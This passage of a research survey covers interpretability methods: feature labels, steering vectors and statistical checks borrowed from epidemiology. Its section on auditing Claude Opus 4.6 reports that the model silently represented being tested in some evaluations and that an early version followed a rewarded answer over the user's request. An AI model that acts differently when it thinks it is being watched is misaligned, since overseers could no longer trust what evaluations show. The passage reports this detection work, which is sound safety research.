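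Suppressing 55 of the confounded features together in Llama raised accuracy on held-out questions from 61.9% to 63.0% and reduced average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. Suppressing the same number of random features changed almost nothing. The accuracy gain is a net increase of about 77 right answers on about 7,000 questions, but the net figure does not show how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

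The same limitation applies to the features that seemed to have no effect. A feature that corrected 100 wrong answers and made 100 correct answers wrong would leave accuracy unchanged. In Gemma, more than half of the pure incorrectness features changed accuracy, so the tiny average for the whole group partly reflects gains and losses that canceled out.

Some of these features may also be unrelated to mistakes. When Patel and colleagues divided questions at the median entropy and kept the middle half, only 7.5% of the pure incorrectness features in Llama and 16.4% in Gemma stayed in that category. Most moved to the confounded one. They tested thousands of features at a threshold of p < 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were two-sided, 10,000 unrelated features would produce about 250 chance findings in the right direction. Classifiers based on the pure incorrectness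 features predicted right and wrong answers barely better than chance, which is consistent with some of those features being chance findings.

Other evidence suggests that no single feature is likely to have a large effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that individual SAE features in GPT-2 explain less than 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explain more than 35%. If the information is spread across many features, suppressing one may do little even when it really is associated with mistakes.

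### Effects averaged over prompts

Suppressing a feature tests what the feature does, which a correlation cannot establish. But researchers usually report only the average result over a dataset, and that average can hide large differences between prompts.

Tan (2024), in *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes running into this problem twice. One case involved a standard task in which a model must complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". Researchers call this order of names ABBA, and they call the version that begins "When Tom and Anna" BABA. An SAE feature seemed important for the task when Tan averaged over all the sentences, but its activations showed that it was involved only in the BABA version. A label such as "identifies who receives the drink" would therefore be wrong about every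 ABBA sentence in the dataset.

In the discussion below the note, Tan recommends reporting the variance of an effect alongside its mean. A large variance shows that the effect differs between prompts, but not why. Tan also warns that testing one possible explanation after another until something fits would amount to p-hacking, because some subgroup will differ by chance.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder to separate different claims about a model's refusals. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activity, the two are associated. If changing the activity alters how often the model refuses across a set of prompts, the change has an average causal effect. Neither result shows whether a particular change would have made the model refuse one particular jailbreak, because that is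 a question about a single case.

Interpretability researchers can measure individual effects more directly than doctors can. A patient can't both take a drug and not take it, but a network can process the same prompt with and without a change to its activity, so researchers can see the effect on each prompt before averaging. It is harder to know whether the change altered only the intended concept, and Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without controlled supervision.

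### Prompts that steering pushes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied Tan's other case, steering, on a larger scale in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested it on 40 datasets with two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed a trait such as short-sightedness. To make a steering vector, they took the model's activity on the answer with the trait, subtracted its activity on the other answer, and averaged the difference over many questions. They then added the vector to the model's activity at different strengths and measured the gap between the two answers' scores.

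They defined "steerability" as the slope of this gap as the strength increases. A positive slope means that adding more of the vector favors the trait. Because the slope of an average line is the average of the individual slopes, a dataset's steerability is exactly the mean of the steerabilities of its questions. It can therefore be positive even if, on many of those questions, the vector works against the trait it is named for.

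Such reversals were common. In many of the less steerable datasets, steering pushed almost half of the questions the wrong way. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) gives the range for the affected cases as 3% to 50%. In some datasets the slopes formed two separate clusters, so few questions behaved like the average.

How well steering worked depended partly on the format of the answers. In some datasets, it worked better when the answer with the trait was option A, and in others when it was option B. Whether that answer was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. Tan and colleagues had balanced these formats before computing the vectors, so the model's general preference for one letter was not the cause. Format differences explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

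In a thesis released in February 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the training examples that predict unreliable steering. Using 36 of these datasets and Llama 2 7B, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences between paired answers pointed in similar directions. The geometry makes this plausible. Suppose that each difference $u_j$ has length 1 and that the steering vector is their mean, $v$. The average cosine similarity between the differences and the vector is then

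$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{u_j\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert} = \lVert v\rVert$$

which is the length of the vector. It is 1 if all the differences point the same way. If half of them point in one direction and half in another at a right angle to it, it is about 0.71. The steering vector then lies halfway between the two, in a direction that none of the examples has.

Steering was also more reliable when activity on the two kinds of answer was well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behavior. The results fit this view, but they come from correlations across datasets for one model. A researcher can use them to judge that a vector for short-sightedness is likely to be unreliable, but not to identify which prompts it will push the wrong way.

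### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

In the cases Tan and colleagues studied, the average effect usually had the intended sign, though some prompts were exceptions. Torop and colleagues found directions whose average effect has the wrong sign, which they call inverted steering vectors. These directions detect a concept well, but adding them to the model's activity makes the concept less likely to appear in the output.

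They studied attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, using five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). To get a concept's direction for each head, they subtracted the head's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it. They then added this direction, at more than 40 positive and negative strengths, to each head that detected the concept well.

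For each combination of model and concept, Torop and colleagues picked three inverted directions using one set of questions and measured them again on another. Many still showed a strong reversal. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97 as a detector, yet the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as they added more of it. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the reversals recurred on the second set of questions. But these examples don't show how common inverted directions are, because the researchers searched for them.

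An air conditioner behaves in a similar way. It runs hardest on hot days, so its power use is a good sign of heat, but turning it up cools the room. A simple equation shows how a head could do the same. Let $c$ be the strength of a concept in the text, $h$ the head's activity and $y$ the concept's strength in the output, with

$$h = c \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = 3c - h$$

In ordinary text, $y = 2c$, so the head's activity and the output rise together. But if someone adds 1 to $h$ without changing $c$, $y$ falls by 1. Torop and colleagues found that adding an inverted direction makes later heads respond as if the concept were absent. They treat this as a way to recognize such directions, not as an explanation of them, and they do not establish that the heads work as in this example.

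This error comes from inferring what a direction does from what it detects, not from aggregation. Dividing the texts into subgroups might not reveal the error, since a direction could both detect and suppress the concept in every subgroup. Measuring the average effect of adding the direction would have revealed the effect's sign. Ying and colleagues found a milder mismatch between detection and effect. Their general truth direction detected falsehoods across many kinds of text, but steering with it made the model slightly worse at choosing correct answers, while steering with directions specific to one kind of text made the model better at it.

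The gap is easy to overlook because interpretability papers often don't explain how their evidence supports their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. An extended audit of 30 papers had the same result, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so it adds little evidence about the papers' main text. Both samples were too selective to show how common the omission is in the field.

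Measuring the effect of every direction by generating text takes a lot of compute. Torop and colleagues instead ran the model on questions alone and checked whether adding a direction made later heads respond as if the concept were present or absent. This test classified 81% of 90 selected directions correctly. They then applied the test to an established steering method that adds together the directions of the heads that best detect the concept, and reversed the sign of any direction that failed.

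The correction improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. Without steering, Gemma answered 71% of the test questions truthfully. The uncorrected method left this figure at 71% when it was supposed to increase truthfulness, and raised the figure to 75% when it was supposed to reduce truthfulness. With the signs corrected, the figures were 82% and 65%. These are averages over questions, so a direction with the right sign may still push some answers the wrong way.

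## Checks borrowed from epidemiology and social science

Epidemiologists and social scientists have developed several checks for the kinds of error described so far. Interpretability researchers already use parts of some of these checks on features, usually without mentioning the other fields. Other checks have only been proposed for this use.

### Sampling firings by stratum

A simple random sample of a country may include hardly anyone from a small minority. Pollsters who want to know what that minority thinks therefore divide the population into strata, such as regions or age groups, and draw people at random from each one. For a feature, the strata could be combinations of activation strength, corpus and language. A researcher would draw firings at random from each stratum, judge whether the label fits each firing, and report the share that fits in each stratum.

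Sixty firings per stratum is a reasonable number. If a share $q$ of a stratum's firings are exceptions to the label, the chance that $n$ random firings include no exceptions is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% with $n = 60$ gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

so 60 firings without an exception put the exception rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. Getting it below 1% would take 299 firings. If 6 of the 60 are exceptions, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%. All of this assumes that the firings are independent. Firings from the same document tend to resemble each other, so the researcher should take no more than one from each document.

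The work grows with the number of strata. Four bands of strength, three corpora and three languages make 36 strata and 2,160 firings, which take 12 hours to judge at 20 seconds each. That is practical for a feature that a safety investigation depends on, but not for a whole dictionary unless a language model does the judging. Some strata will also show no exceptions by chance. If the exception rate were 5% in all 36, this would happen in one or two of them.

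Paulo and colleagues stratified by activation strength, dividing the range into tenths. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer gets up to ten of a feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. The judge must then distinguish up to 50 texts on which the feature fires, spread over the same quarters, from random texts. A harder version replaces the random texts with texts on which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires but the original feature does not. This is close to the discrimination scoring that McCann proposes. Separate studies have compared corpora and languages, but reporting a label's accuracy for every combination of strength, corpus and language is still a proposal.

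The choice of strata can change the result. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. A judge had to spot the one example out of five on which a feature did not fire, with six trials for each tenth of the feature's range. The researchers first compared stable and unstable features that fired equally often, and found no difference in interpretability. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature was clearly interpretable. They then concentrated on a lower band, where they already had evidence that stable features did better. They disclose this choice; otherwise, readers could mistake the results for that band for results about the whole dictionary.

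### Carrying a result to other text

Results by stratum also let researchers estimate how well a label will work on a different mixture of text. Demographers use the same method, called standardization, to compare death rates in countries with different age structures. They use each country's death rate for every age group to calculate what its overall rate would be if the countries had the same mix of ages.

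In the invented example below, a feature has the label "error messages". A researcher has checked 60 of its firings in each of three kinds of text and wants to know how far to trust the label in a coding assistant.

| Kind of text | Firings that fit the label | Share of firings in the corpus | Share of firings in the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 57 of 60 (95%) | 90% | 20% |
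| Computer code | 24 of 60 (40%) | 5% | 75% |
| Korean | 42 of 60 (70%) | 5% | 5% |

If $m_s$ is the share of firings that come from stratum $s$ in the new text, and $a_s$ is the label's accuracy in that stratum, then

$$\text{share that fits in the new text} = \sum_s m_s\, a_s$$

The label fits 91% of firings in the corpus but only 52.5% in the coding assistant. The second figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, nearly all of it from the code stratum, so the researcher should check more firings there. The researcher can get the new weights by running the model on the assistant's traffic and counting firings, without judging any of them.

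Standardization assumes that, within a stratum, the label fits equally often in text from any source. If the corpus contains mostly Python and the assistant handles mostly C++, the 40% may be wrong. The method also gives no estimate for a stratum missing from the corpus.

Checking a label only against text on which the feature fires leaves out the text on which it doesn't. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that the most common human evaluation, in which raters look only at strongly activating inputs, measures just one aspect of a label's accuracy. The researcher also needs to know how often the feature fires on text that fits the label, but a uniform sample of a corpus will contain very little such text.

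*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative inputs more often than random sampling would. To correct for this, an input that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. In tests on vision models, this method made it about 30 times cheaper to estimate how well a description matched a neuron's activity across all inputs.

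Even perfect accuracy in every stratum would not rule out confounding like that of feature 14138, the apparent "reasoning" feature.

### Adding individual records to group data

Group data alone cannot show whether they are misleading, so Wakefield (2009) argues in *Multi-level modelling, the ecologic fallacy, and hybrid study designs* that the only solution is to add data on individuals. Any other correction depends on assumptions that nobody can check, as Wakefield (2007) explains in *Ecologic Studies Revisited*. Epidemiologists therefore use hybrid designs, which combine group data on everyone with individual data on a sample. The sample can be small, with proposals cited in *Design Issues in Small-Area Studies of Environment and Health* ranging from 10–50 people to 100–150.

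Haneuse, Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for monitoring and evaluation of resource-limited national antiretroviral therapy programs*, show how much a well-chosen sample can achieve. HIV clinics in Malawi report totals for each quarter's new patients to the health ministry, such as the number of women and the number of adults, but not the number of adult women. A one-time survey had collected about 82,900 individual records, so the researchers could turn these into totals and compare the two kinds of data.

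They examined whether patients at private clinics were less likely than those at public clinics to die, stop treatment or drop out within six months. The table gives the odds ratio for patients who registered in 2005. A ratio of 1 means the two kinds of clinic did equally well, and a lower ratio favors private clinics.

| Data | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All patient records | 0.31 | 0.20 to 0.48 |
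| Totals for 1,518 groups of patients | 1.08 | 0.99 to 1.19 |
| 5,000 records sampled by outcome | 0.39 | 0.13 to 1.14 |
| 5,000 records sampled by outcome and type of clinic | 0.31 | 0.19 to 0.50 |

The totals hid a large difference, and their narrow confidence interval made the wrong answer look reliable. In a two-phase design, researchers use the group data to decide whose records to collect. Here, sampling by both outcome and type of clinic gave nearly the same result as using all the records. Only 302 patients at private clinics had a bad outcome, and the sample included all of them. A sample of 5,000 split evenly by outcome alone would include about 47 of them.

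In Malawi, individual records take a lot of work to collect because someone has to copy them from paper cards. A program can easily list every firing of a feature, but judging what each one means is harder and may require an expert's attention or a trace of the circuit behind it.

A two-phase design would suit this situation, though it is only a proposal for features. Suppose that a language model judges 10,000 firings and decides that the label fits 9,700 of them and not the other 300. An expert then checks 100 accepted firings and 100 rejected ones, and finds that the label really fits 94 of the accepted ones and 30 of the rejected ones. The estimated accuracy is

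$$0.97\times 0.94 + 0.03\times 0.30 \approx 0.92$$

A simple random sample of 200 would have included only about six of the rejected firings, too few to show what the exceptions have in common.

The expert could still miss a rare mode that the language model had wrongly accepted. If the mode made up 1% of the accepted firings, a sample of 100 would contain no examples of it 37% of the time.

### Comparing independent coders

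Researchers who study interviews often have several people code the same transcripts separately and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. Kim and colleagues designed DECODE around this idea and tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each labeled every feature. DECODE splits the labels into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates a consensus score. A phrase counts fully if its group includes phrases from all three models, half if it includes phrases from two, and not at all if it includes phrases from only one. Each label also gets test scores for detection, fuzzing, and how close its meaning is to the texts that make the feature fire.

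Three interpretability researchers used DECODE to sort the features into five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels match the pattern in the examples | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
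| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By these counts, most failures come from the SAE, and better explainers would not fix them. However, a feature with several modes could easily look noisy, since its 20 examples might share no single pattern. Kim and colleagues accept that polysemantic features may need their own category.

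The totals are also rough. Each expert gave a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended these judgments to the rest. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 categorized 233 features without seeing the experts' answers. Against these labels, the experts' own judgments had an average F1 score of 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's had 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features were harder than average for the classifier, so it may do better on the others.

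The experts caught problems that automatic scores missed. A baseline that used only the scores classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained. One expert noticed that feature 13143 fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Both labels were accurate, and the expert found the problem only by comparing the two features.

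Pooling the judgments of all three experts raised the F1 score to 0.62, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for each expert's session with the classifier's help. This is weak evidence for consensus, because most of the improvement came from replacing the classifier's judgments with human ones. Together, the experts had judged all 233 features by hand. The replacement produced a net gain of 158 correct answers over the three sessions, while majority voting among the experts added only 9.

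Agreement between coders is good evidence only if they make different mistakes. If three coders each mislabel 10% of features independently, all three are wrong about only 0.1% of them. If they share the same biases, all three could be wrong about as many as 10%, and the consensus score would not reveal the errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk and use the test scores as a second check, but Llama both writes labels and does some of the scoring. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Qwen and Mistral models test only each other's labels, though they may still share some biases.

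People can also absorb the explainers' biases. One expert read the consensus phrases before the examples and later changed the ratings of three features to "well explained". The two experts who looked at the examples first did not.

Results from van der Ben and colleagues suggest giving each explainer its own random sample of firings. Features largely kept their relative detection scores when a different explainer wrote the labels, with intraclass correlations of 0.75 for Pythia-160M and 0.85 for Apertus-8B, but not when the same explainer got a new sample. Comparing three explainers on the same examples therefore misses the larger disagreement that comes from sampling. Similar wording isn't enough to show that labels are reliable either, because labels stayed similar even when their scores varied a lot.

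Using several coders for a single important feature takes little time. The experts in the DECODE study needed about a minute per judgment, and each finished the whole procedure in around two hours.

### Bounds from published summaries

All of these checks require access to individual firings. A company might publish only how often a feature fires in its users' conversations and keep the conversations private. In 1953, the sociologists Duncan and Davis proposed the method of bounds for cases where only totals are available. It calculates every answer compatible with those totals. Applying it to features is still only a proposal.

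Suppose that a feature labeled "legal text" fires on 2% of tokens, and 3% of tokens are in legal text. If $F$ is the firing rate and $C$ is the concept's rate, the share of tokens with both must satisfy

$$\max(0,\, F + C - 1) \;\le\; \text{share with both} \;\le\; \min(F,\, C)$$

The feature therefore fires and the label fits on between 0 and 2% of tokens. Since the feature fires on 2% of tokens, the label may fit anywhere from 0 to 100% of its firings.

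Now suppose that the company publishes the figures separately for two equal halves of the corpus.

| | Tokens on which the feature fires | Tokens in legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Half A | 4% | 0.5% |
| Half B | 0% | 5.5% |
| Both together | 2% | 3% |

All of the firings are in half A, where at most 0.5% of tokens can have both a firing and the labeled property. The label therefore fits at most 0.5 / 4, or 12.5%, of the firings. The overall rates are the same as before, but the breakdown by half is enough to prove that the label is wrong for at least seven out of eight firings.

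The bounds require no assumptions, and dividing the corpus more finely can only narrow them. If each part were a single token, they would give the exact answer. But they can rarely prove that a label is right, because the lower bound rises above zero only if the two rates add up to more than 100% in some part of the corpus. That is unlikely for a sparse feature unless the parts are very small.

Goodman proposed a regression method in the same year that gives a single answer instead of a range. For each part $i$ of the corpus, it assumes that

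$$C_i = a\,(1 - F_i) + b\,F_i$$

where $b$ is the share of firings that fit the label and $a$ is the share of other tokens that have the concept. The method's main assumption is that $a$ and $b$ are the same in every part. In the legal example, half B gives $a = 5.5\%$, and half A then gives $b = -120\%$, which is impossible.

If Goodman's method gives an impossible estimate, its assumption must be wrong, but a plausible estimate can be just as wrong with no sign of it. Suppose a "reasoning" feature fires on 1% of tokens in one half of a corpus and 3% in the other, and reasoning occurs on 1.4% and 2.8% of tokens, respectively. Goodman's method estimates that the label fits 71% of firings, but the bounds allow anything from 0 to 95%. The second half may contain more arithmetic problems, and therefore more reasoning and more of the words that trigger the feature, even if the feature never fires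 on a reasoning token.

The assumption can fail badly in voting data. An article from Harvard Medical School describes an example from the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did better in regions with more Black residents, although Black voters were less likely to support him. White voters must therefore have been more likely to support him in these regions. Goodman's regression would have attributed some of their votes to Black voters.

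*A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) combines bounds with a statistical model. The method keeps each precinct's estimate within its bounds, which rules out impossible results. To choose a value within the bounds, the basic version assumes that the true rates in all precincts come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 100%. Precincts with narrow bounds then provide information about those with wide ones. King acknowledges that no such method can be accurate in every case, because the individual data are missing.

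A more recent method, from *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* by Jiang, King and colleagues, gives a range instead of a single answer. It makes a weaker assumption, allowing a group's behavior to vary linearly with the makeup of its area. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 8,430 datasets with known answers. In the 88% that met their rule for using the method, the ranges were about 44% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds and still contained the truth about 99% of the time. This is a good record, but features may not vary across a corpus the way voters vary across precincts.

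These methods all require very little calculation. But a researcher who has the firings should count how many fit the label instead of estimating the number.

### Modeling variation between inputs and domains

Multilevel models suit cases where a relation may differ between groups. Subramanian and colleagues used one to reanalyze Robinson's census data, estimating differences between people and between states at the same time. Illiteracy varied substantially between states, and the states' racial and immigrant makeup did not account for this. Allowing for state differences considerably weakened the individual-level association of illiteracy with race and birthplace. Illiteracy was higher among both Black and white people in states with school segregation laws, and the difference was larger for Black people. Robinson's figure of 0.203 for race was therefore an average over states in which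 the relation between race and illiteracy differed greatly.

The same approach could describe how the effect of steering varies. Let $y_{ij}$ be the effect on prompt $i$ in domain $j$, where the domains might be medicine, law and so on. A simple model is

$$y_{ij} = \beta + \gamma z_j + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $z_j$ is a known property of the domain, such as whether its questions have yes-or-no answers, and has the same role as the segregation laws. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the difference this property makes. The term $u_j$ is the rest of the domain's departure from the average effect $\beta$, and $e_{ij}$ is the prompt's departure from its domain's average. The model assumes that $u_j$ and $e_{ij}$ follow bell curves with standard deviations $\tau$ and $\sigma$.

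Suppose $\gamma$ is zero, $\beta$ is 2 points, $\tau$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is 4. For a new prompt from an unfamiliar domain, the effect has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so steering will push about 34% of such prompts the wrong way. In a domain where the average effect is known to be 6, it will push about 7% the wrong way.

The model also helps with domains that have few prompts. If four medical prompts have an average effect of 10, some of the difference from 2 is probably luck. The model gives the domain's own average a weight of

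$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n} = \frac{9}{9+16/4} \approx 0.69$$

and estimates the effect in medicine as about 7.5. With 100 prompts, the weight would be 0.98.

Researchers already use multilevel models on related problems. *DEPART* (2026) describes one that models the accuracy of multilingual language models with separate terms for the model, the benchmark and the language. Van der Ben and colleagues used a similar method to divide the variance in label scores among its sources. Simulation scores measure how well a judge predicts a feature's activity token by token. For these scores in Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For detection scores in Apertus-8B, the corpus accounted for 50% and the type of SAE for 11%. Applying a multilevel model to steering effects, as in the equation above, is a proposal.

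Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why groups should be kept separate. They divided prompts into strata, each containing prompts with the same task, answer and length. When they instead fitted probes to all of a task's prompts together, differences between strata typically accounted for most of the result. Such a result mainly reflects differences in answer and prompt length, much as Robinson's state correlations mainly reflected differences between states.

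Averaging a feature's strength and the output's sensitivity to it before multiplying them can give a wrong estimate of the feature's effect. Suppose that a feature has a strength of 10 on half of the prompts, where the output doesn't depend on it, and is inactive on the other half, where the output would change by 1 for each unit of strength. Multiplying the average strength of 5 by the average sensitivity of 0.5 suggests that removing the feature changes the output by 2.5 on average, but removing it has no effect on any prompt.

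Measuring effects on many prompts takes computing time. A faster approximation estimates the effect for one prompt with a single backward pass through the model, the calculation used in training to find how the output responds to small changes. Guo and colleagues found that, when removing a single feature had some effect, this estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from probes. The approximation is less reliable for large changes, so a researcher should check some of the estimates by steering the model.

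The bell curves are the model's weakest part. In some of the datasets that Tan and colleagues studied, the steering effects formed two separate clusters, which a single bell curve would describe badly. A plot of the individual effects would show this. The model can explain why domains differ only if the researcher includes the right property as $z_j$, and its predictions for a new domain depend on that domain resembling the old ones.

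### A reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum reporting checklist for studies that use automatic label scores. Someone who relies on the label of one feature needs somewhat different information. The checklist below uses the invented "error messages" feature as an example. Any item can be marked "not tested", which is more useful than leaving it out.

| What to report | Example |
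|---|---|
| Where the feature comes from | Layer 20, dictionary of 16,000 features, about 60 active per token |
| Text and examples behind the label | 10 million tokens, 90% of firings in English web pages; 40 firings drawn at random from four bands of strength |
| Who wrote and tested the label | Two different language models; a person checked 180 firings |
| Accuracy in each stratum, with counts | English 57 of 60, code 24 of 60, Korean 42 of 60 |
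| Overall accuracy, and for what mixture of text | 91% in the corpus, 52.5% in the coding assistant |
| Known exceptions | In code, many firings are on routine log entries |
| How often the feature fires on text that fits the label | 35 of 60 new texts containing error messages |
| Whether the label separates the feature from similar ones | Right in 80% of pairs, against eight neighbors |
| Whether conclusions hold in other dictionaries | Yes with 65,000 features; other sizes not tested |
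| Effect on the output, with its spread | Average of +2 points over 200 prompts; wrong direction on 34% |

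## Describing each activation instead of each feature

A feature label still summarizes thousands of firings in one phrase, even when researchers report its accuracy carefully. The alternative is to describe each activation separately. Earlier methods trained language models to answer questions about activations, but this training needed examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented a method from Anthropic that doesn't need such examples.

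### From an activation to a text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this description, $z$, and produces an activation, $R(z)$. Training adjusts both models to bring $R(z)$ closer to the original activation $h$. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

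$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and a reconstructor that always produced the mean would get 0. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure compares vectors rather than claims, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, so the description doesn't have to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They acknowledge that this initial training introduces unknown biases.

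An NLA also describes all the active features in an activation together, rather than one feature as a label does. Nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a particular statement in the description. Someone who wants to know what one unit in a circuit diagram does still needs a label for that unit.

### Testing the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation contained. In one, a grader answered questions about the original text from the description alone. Scores rose during training, though for Opus 4.6 accuracy on classification questions rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so these results don't show that the descriptions add anything to the text.

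The researchers also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The strongest tests changed the model's behavior. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. When they added enough of this difference, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit", but it ended in the intended rhyme only about half the time.

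Adding "mouse" to the description might simply have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this objection. The user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description produced a direction that made odd answers more common, although the edit named no number. But the original behavior was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

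### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its checks before releasing Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers found the same pattern in four more transcripts, each with a different language, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language, and later found such examples.

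The audit also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model represents its situation as a test. For each transcript, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if a grader found such a sign in any description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of Opus 4.6's transcripts counted as aware in a test of destructive actions while coding, and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure for ordinary use of claude.ai was under 1%. In the destructive-coding test, the model never said in its output that it suspected a test.

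The measure exceeded 5% in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model wrote nothing about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 4% as a rough noise level because the grader flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence by itself. There is better evidence that the measure is useful for comparing conditions. It rose when the researchers steered the model toward representing a test and fell when they steered it away, and rewriting prompts to be more realistic tended to lower it.

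### Unsupported statements

The descriptions often contain false details. For the rabbit couplet, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were more often right than names or quotations, and that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings by another method.

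Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how common the problem is in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge split each description into claims and checked them against the text the model had read. Another judge saw only the description and answered questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense.

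| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they occupy | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

A description with the right theme and invented details can be useful even though most of its claims are unsupported. For example, one source text gave a performer's stage name and then the performer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was correctly about a person's real name, but the three names it gave were all wrong.

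These percentages don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation. If an activation encodes a plan to write "rabbit", a description that mentions a rabbit may be correct even though nothing in the text so far supports it. But planning doesn't explain many of the invented names and quotations.

It is unclear whether more training helps. In Anthropic's Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. But the descriptions also carried more specific information about each text.

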